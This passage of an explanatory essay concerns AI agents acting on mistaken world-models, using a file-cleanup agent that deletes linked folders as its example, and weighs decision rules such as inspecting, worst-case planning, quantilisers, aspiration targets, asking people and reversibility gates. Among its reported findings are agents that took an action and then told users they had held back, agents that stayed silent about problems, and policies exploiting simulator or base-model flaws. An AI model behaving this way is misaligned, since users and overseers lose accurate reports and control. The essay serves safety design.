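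Robotics researchers see related effects when they train policies inside learned simulators. On one set of simulated tasks in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), training in the least accurate simulator raised the success rate by only 0.8 points, compared with 13.8 and 33.4 points in two more accurate ones. *HaWMPO* (2026) penalised simulated episodes that seemed unrealistic. Its policies succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time, 15 points more than before training and 6.9 points more than with an earlier method of training in a simulator. We would expect both results if policies had been learning to exploit the simulator's errors, but neither shows this directly, since policies may also simply learn less from an inaccurate simulator.

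Other evidence is more favourable to learned simulators. In *WoVR+* (2026), success rates in the simulator and on a real robot correlated at 0.97 across six task-policy combinations. But *WoVR+* made this comparison before training any policy in the simulator, so it can't reveal errors that only training would expose. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns after training on a simple control task and found only small differences, probably because the agent planned just a few steps ahead and replanned after each step.

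In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the simulators' errors. They took successful robot demonstrations, altered the actions partway through, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. On one set of tasks, a published world-model predicted success for 79 per cent of the sequences that failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was only 0.002 higher for successful sequences than for failed ones, so a planner relying on it could hardly tell them apart.

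Xu, Hu and colleagues trained the world-model further on the altered sequences without changing its design. False predictions of success fell to 30 per cent and the difference in scores rose to 0.282, though the model also wrongly predicted failure for 38 per cent of successes, up from 31. The improvement suggests that the model lacked data and was not misspecified. The kind of data mattered more than the amount. With equal numbers of failures, those made by altering a successful demonstration produced a difference of 0.124, while those from the robot's ordinary attempts produced one of 0.014. A model most easily learns what an action does by seeing different actions taken from the same starting point.

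### Signs that the model is at fault

A developer can look for three signs in an agent's record, but each can have another cause.

| Sign | Another possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Steady surprise: events the agent considers unlikely keep happening | It has little experience of them | See whether the surprise fades as experience grows |
| Repeated disappointment: chosen actions do worse than predicted | The optimiser's curse | Carry out some actions picked at random and compare them with their predictions |
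| Errors that survive more data | All the data come from the same few actions | Add results for actions the agent avoids |

If an agent's chosen actions turn out worse than predicted, but its predictions for randomly picked actions are right on average, the shortfall comes from choosing among noisy estimates. If the predictions for randomly picked actions are also too optimistic, the world-model is biased.

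The agent with two tools shows none of these signs while it uses only A, so their absence does not prove that a model is sound. The developer has to make the agent use B to expose the error. If it uses both tools equally, it keeps expecting 74 per cent from A and getting 60, and expecting 64 per cent from B and getting 80, whether it has used them a hundred times or a million.

The developer should also check what else changes when the agent learns something. Good results from B should raise the agent's estimate for B and leave its estimate for A unchanged. If the estimate for A rises too, the model links the two estimates, and more trials of B will not separate them.

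The developer could let the cleanup agent delete linked folders in a disposable project, then show it which original files disappeared. If the agent only lacked data, it should start inspecting folders after a few losses. If it instead blames each loss on something else, such as another program or a faulty disk, its model may not include links. The developer would then have to tell the agent that a folder can be a link and check whether it uses that explanation for the next loss.

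## Setting decision rules for an agent that may be mistaken

Testing will miss some of an agent's false beliefs, so a designer also needs a decision rule that limits the harm when the agent is wrong. The agent can gather more information before it acts, plan for the worst case, settle for an option it rates below the highest, or ask a person. Each of these rules loses some value when the agent's beliefs are correct.

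### Looking before acting

Suppose the agent in the cleanup example doesn't know whether one folder in a thousand is a link or one in a hundred. As before, inspecting is worth 1.0 less per folder than deleting at the lower rate and 8.0 more at the higher one. With w as the agent's belief in the higher rate, it should inspect when:

8w > 1 − w, that is, when w > 1/9

The agent therefore has to be about 89 per cent sure of the lower rate before it deletes without looking.

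The agent also learns from each folder it inspects. If it starts by treating the two rates as equally likely, it needs to find about 230 copies in a row before its belief in the higher rate falls to one ninth. If the lower rate is the true one, the agent gives up about 230 points by making those inspections, which is less than a quarter of the loss from destroying one set of originals. Finding a single link multiplies the odds of the higher rate by ten, and the agent then needs to find about 254 more copies to return the odds to their earlier level.

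This rule works only if the agent thinks of inspecting and has a tool that reveals links. Precautions can also lose more than they save, as the air freight orders in STOCKTAKE did.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

To find the one-ninth threshold, the agent averages over its models of the world, so it has to say how likely each one is. A pessimistic planner needs only a set M of plausible models and, like an infra-Bayesian agent, judges each policy π by its worst case:

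maximise over π: the minimum of V(π, m) over all m in M

With the two link rates as the plausible models, the worst-case value is −0.1 for deleting, 0 for doing nothing and 7.9 for inspecting, so the planner inspects. This rule doesn't use w, which is the main argument for it when an agent's probabilities are unreliable.

Maximising the worst pay-off can also leave the agent doing nothing. Inspecting is worth 8 − 10p, which is negative when the link rate p is above 0.8. If the agent can't rule out a rate of 0.9, it does nothing, however unlikely that rate is. One remedy is to minimise the worst regret, which is how far an action can fall short of the best action for the true rate. Over all rates from 0 to 1, inspecting falls short by at most 2 points, while doing nothing can fall short by 10 and deleting by 1,000, so the agent inspects. None of these versions of the rule helps if every model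 in the set leaves out links.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, show how a pessimistic agent can get stuck on a familiar option. Their agent chooses repeatedly between two arms, but its training data cover only one, which pays out half the time. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, the agent always chooses the known arm. An agent that averages over its models tries the unknown arm a few times and then commits to one. It loses a little if the unknown arm is worse and gains a lot if it is much better.

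Ni and colleagues then built an averaging agent, NEUBAY, for 33 sets of recorded data, mostly from simulated robots. It learns 100 models of the robot's world and trains its policy inside them with no penalty for uncertainty. It ends an imagined run only when the models disagree more than they ever do on the recorded data. The best pessimistic methods still scored higher on the main benchmarks, averaging 83.6 against NEUBAY's 80.1 on a group of walking and running tasks from D4RL, and 73.3 against 64.7 on another from NeoRL. On these scales, 0 is roughly the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert one.

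Which approach did better depended on the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets that covered a fair range of actions, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. This makes sense because a pessimistic method stays close to the recorded actions, which works well when those actions are decent but poorly when the data lacks good ones.

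Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY's imagined rewards wherever its models disagreed.

| Strength of penalty | Average score, D4RL (12 datasets) | Average score, NeoRL (9 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

A mild penalty made little difference to the average score on D4RL, and a strong one lowered it. The comparison is biased towards having no penalty, because the researchers had tuned the other settings without one. The effect also varied widely between tasks. On one dataset from a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

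Other work keeps some pessimism. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding a pessimistic policy improved several existing methods. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) applies pessimism to the deployed policy, but separately works out where the agent should gather more data to improve its model. That combination seems sensible for a deployed agent, because the caution is not permanent.

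### Quantilisers

A designer can also stop the agent from pursuing its highest-rated option. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, for example weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

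P(a) ≤ P_base(a) / q

If the agent chooses from the top tenth of actions, the limit is ten times. The expected harm from side effects that the agent's utility function leaves out is also at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution.

In the cleanup example, suppose developers inspect such a folder 90 per cent of the time, delete it without looking 8 per cent of the time and leave it alone the other 2 per cent. The agent believes the link rate is 0.001, so it ranks deleting first.

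| Rule | Deletes | Average pay-off if the belief is right | Average pay-off if the true rate is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the developers | 8% | 7.91 | 7.10 |
| Random choice from the top half | 16% | 8.15 | 6.62 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 80% | 8.79 | 1.50 |
| Always take the top-ranked action | 100% | 8.99 | −0.10 |

Choosing from the top tenth gives little protection here because developers already delete carelessly fairly often. If they deleted without looking only once in 10,000 times, the same rule would do so at most once in 1,000. Unlike the worst-case planner, a quantiliser can protect an agent that doesn't know links exist, because the developers' habits reflect caution that is missing from the agent's model.

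Demski and Garrabrant compare choosing from many options to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, while a hard search for the "best" apple may find the rotten one. Searching hard also makes the optimiser's curse worse.

*When to use quantilization* explains when the rule has the best guarantee. If the effects the designer left out can only be harmful, no other rule with the same limit on how much more likely an action can become than under the base distribution achieves more of the stated goal. If the hidden harm is bounded but the hidden benefit is not, the agent may as well maximise. If both are unbounded, only copying the base distribution is safe, because a quantiliser might drop common actions whose hidden benefits offset the harm from others. The post also warns that subtracting a penalty for unusual actions and then maximising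 is no substitute, because the agent can still settle on one bad action and take it every time.

MIRI reports that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the limits on how much the rule can raise an action's probability multiply across steps. If an agent picks from the top tenth of actions at each of three steps, a particular sequence can become 1,000 times as likely. Applying the rule once to whole plans would avoid this, but the number of possible plans grows too fast to rank them all.

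Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted base distribution would come from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why the obvious source, a model trained to imitate people, may fail. They study a related method, common in training language models, that penalises an agent for moving away from a base model. Even an ideal imitator is uncertain what a person would do in situations it has never seen, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. The agent can then amplify that probability. For example, if the imitator gives a 0.5 per cent chance to a reckless deletion that the person would never make, a top-tenth quantiliser may raise it to 5 per cent.

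Cohen and colleagues prove that after a new and simply described event, some policy can score nearly as high as possible with only a small penalty. More training data helps extremely slowly. In an experiment with the Mixtral language model, the agent exploited simple behaviour that the base model was reluctant to rule out, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but nobody can yet run the ideal version.

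### Aspiration-based designs

The SatisfIA project, which Jobst Heitzig helped to start, designs agents that do not maximise. Each agent receives an *aspiration*, which is a target value or range for some expected total. An agent told to buy about 20 apples therefore has no reason to buy 2,000, whereas a satisficer may still maximise.

*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* works through a small case. An agent at home wants 2.5 apples on average. It can stay in (0 apples), walk to the market and buy 3 or 6, or take a bus that gets there in time with probability 2/3. The algorithm goes as follows:

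1. For each action, work out the lowest and highest average the agent could still reach. These are 0 for staying, 3 to 6 for walking and 2 to 4 for the bus.
2. Give each action the target within its range that is closest to 2.5. These are 0, 3 and 2.5.
3. Pick one action with a target at or below 2.5 and one at or above it, then randomise so that the average comes out right. With staying and walking, the agent walks with probability 5/6.
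4. After acting, carry the target forward. An agent that took the bus and arrived now aims for 3.75 apples, because 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

Many pairs of actions would satisfy step 3, so the designer can use safety criteria to choose among them. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once and suggests preferring actions that stay close to a default policy or that avoid states from which the agent could cause great disorder. Without such criteria, an agent can meet a target on average through dangerous extremes. For example, an agent asked to restore the old global temperature could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

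The guarantee holds only if the world-model is correct. If the bus actually arrives one time in three, the agent that takes it gets 1.25 apples on average. Limits on risk have the same weakness. Suppose a designer caps the chance of losing the originals at 0.0005 per folder. An agent that believes the link rate is 0.001 may then delete half the folders without checking them, but if the true rate is 0.01, doing so will lose originals at ten times the capped rate. This design therefore gives a mistaken agent less reason to seek out extreme actions, though it doesn't ensure that the agent will meet its target.

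*Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* also acknowledges that a non-maximising agent could still get someone else to maximise, a gap the project leaves out of scope. The project assumes a hard-coded decision algorithm separate from the world-model, which rules out using a single neural network as the whole agent. The method therefore does not directly fit today's coding agents.

### Asking a person

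Asking is a form of inspection done by someone else. In the cleanup example, asking a person who always knows the answer is better than inspecting if the interruption takes away less than 2 points. A person who approves without checking is much less useful. At a link rate of 0.01, if that person approves more than a fifth of the links, inspecting is better even when the interruption takes away nothing.

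The agent also has to know when to ask, and the models tested so far often get this wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as an instruction that conflicts with another, so the agent should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 per cent of pairs, while acting at random would get at most 25 per cent. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act and held back correctly in 59.1 per cent of the tasks where they should not.

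The agents were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5 per cent of such tasks, compared with 61.8 per cent of tasks that only required reading. Where the warning sign appeared during the task, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had already returned it to the agent, though the agent may not have noticed it. In the worst failures, 2.6 per cent of the runs, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had held back.

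The models date from May 2026 or earlier. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more accurately than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models acted more accurately but held back less accurately. General progress therefore won't necessarily fix the problem, but training aimed at it can help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models passed 75 to 89 per cent of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide whether to ask for it. Rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for asking useful questions, and only those, improved both its questions and its results.

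Some agents respond to whether an action can be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned only part of the results, which could hide a second matching record. In one condition, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. That could be reasonable, but users need to know about a mistake to undo it, and most of the agents that acted told the user about the problem in no more than half of those runs.

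Clarifying questions can also give users false confidence. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people who had answered an assistant's questions could feel better understood and become more willing to accept an answer that still had problems.

Because agents are bad at judging whether an action can be undone, a designer can take part of that judgement away from them. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts tool calls into five classes of reversibility, R0 to R4, and by default requires confirmation for R2 to R4. A call's class depends on the setting as well as the command. For example, an edit to a file may be recoverable from a saved copy, but restoring that copy can erase a colleague's later work.

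*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested such a gate on agents that users had falsely accused of making mistakes. The gate held back destructive commands until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed a second time. The rate at which agents "corrected" work that was already right fell from 41.9 to 11.9 per cent. A written instruction to require evidence did almost as well, at 13.2 per cent. With the gate in place, agents still falsely confessed to mistakes in many runs.

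A gate might not have saved the files in the September case. If the agent had asked "Delete the old mirror?", the developer could easily have said yes. A request that listed the real location of every file would have shown that most of them belonged to the live project.

### Choosing a rule for the cleanup agent

The agent should first establish whether the deletion can be undone. If a tested backup reduces the loss from 1,000 points to 20, inspecting is worthwhile only when the chance of a link is above 2/20, or 0.1. An agent that is unsure whether the chance is 0.001 or 0.01 can then delete without inspecting, because both values are below 0.1.

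If there is no backup, the agent should consider making one. If making it takes away 1 point, backing up and then deleting is worth 8.97 at a link rate of 0.001, almost the same as the 8.99 from deleting at once. At a rate of 0.01, it is worth 8.7, compared with 7.9 for inspecting. Making a backup therefore loses the agent very little if its belief is right and protects it well if its belief is wrong.

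| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| A tested backup exists | Delete, and report it |
| No backup, but the agent can make one cheaply | Back up, then delete |
| No backup possible, and a tool reveals links | Inspect, unless belief in the higher rate is below one ninth |
| No backup possible, and no tool reveals links | Ask, listing the real location of every file |
| As above, and nobody answers | Leave the folder alone |

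In the last row, deleting is still better than waiting if the probability is below the earlier threshold of about 0.0099. But an agent with no way to check for links has little basis for estimating the probability that precisely, and waiting gives up at most 10 points.

The backup must not depend on the belief that may be mistaken. An agent that mistakes the mirror for an ordinary folder might back it up by copying only its links, then delete the original files through them. A snapshot of the whole disk, taken by a separate program before the agent starts, would still contain the live project.
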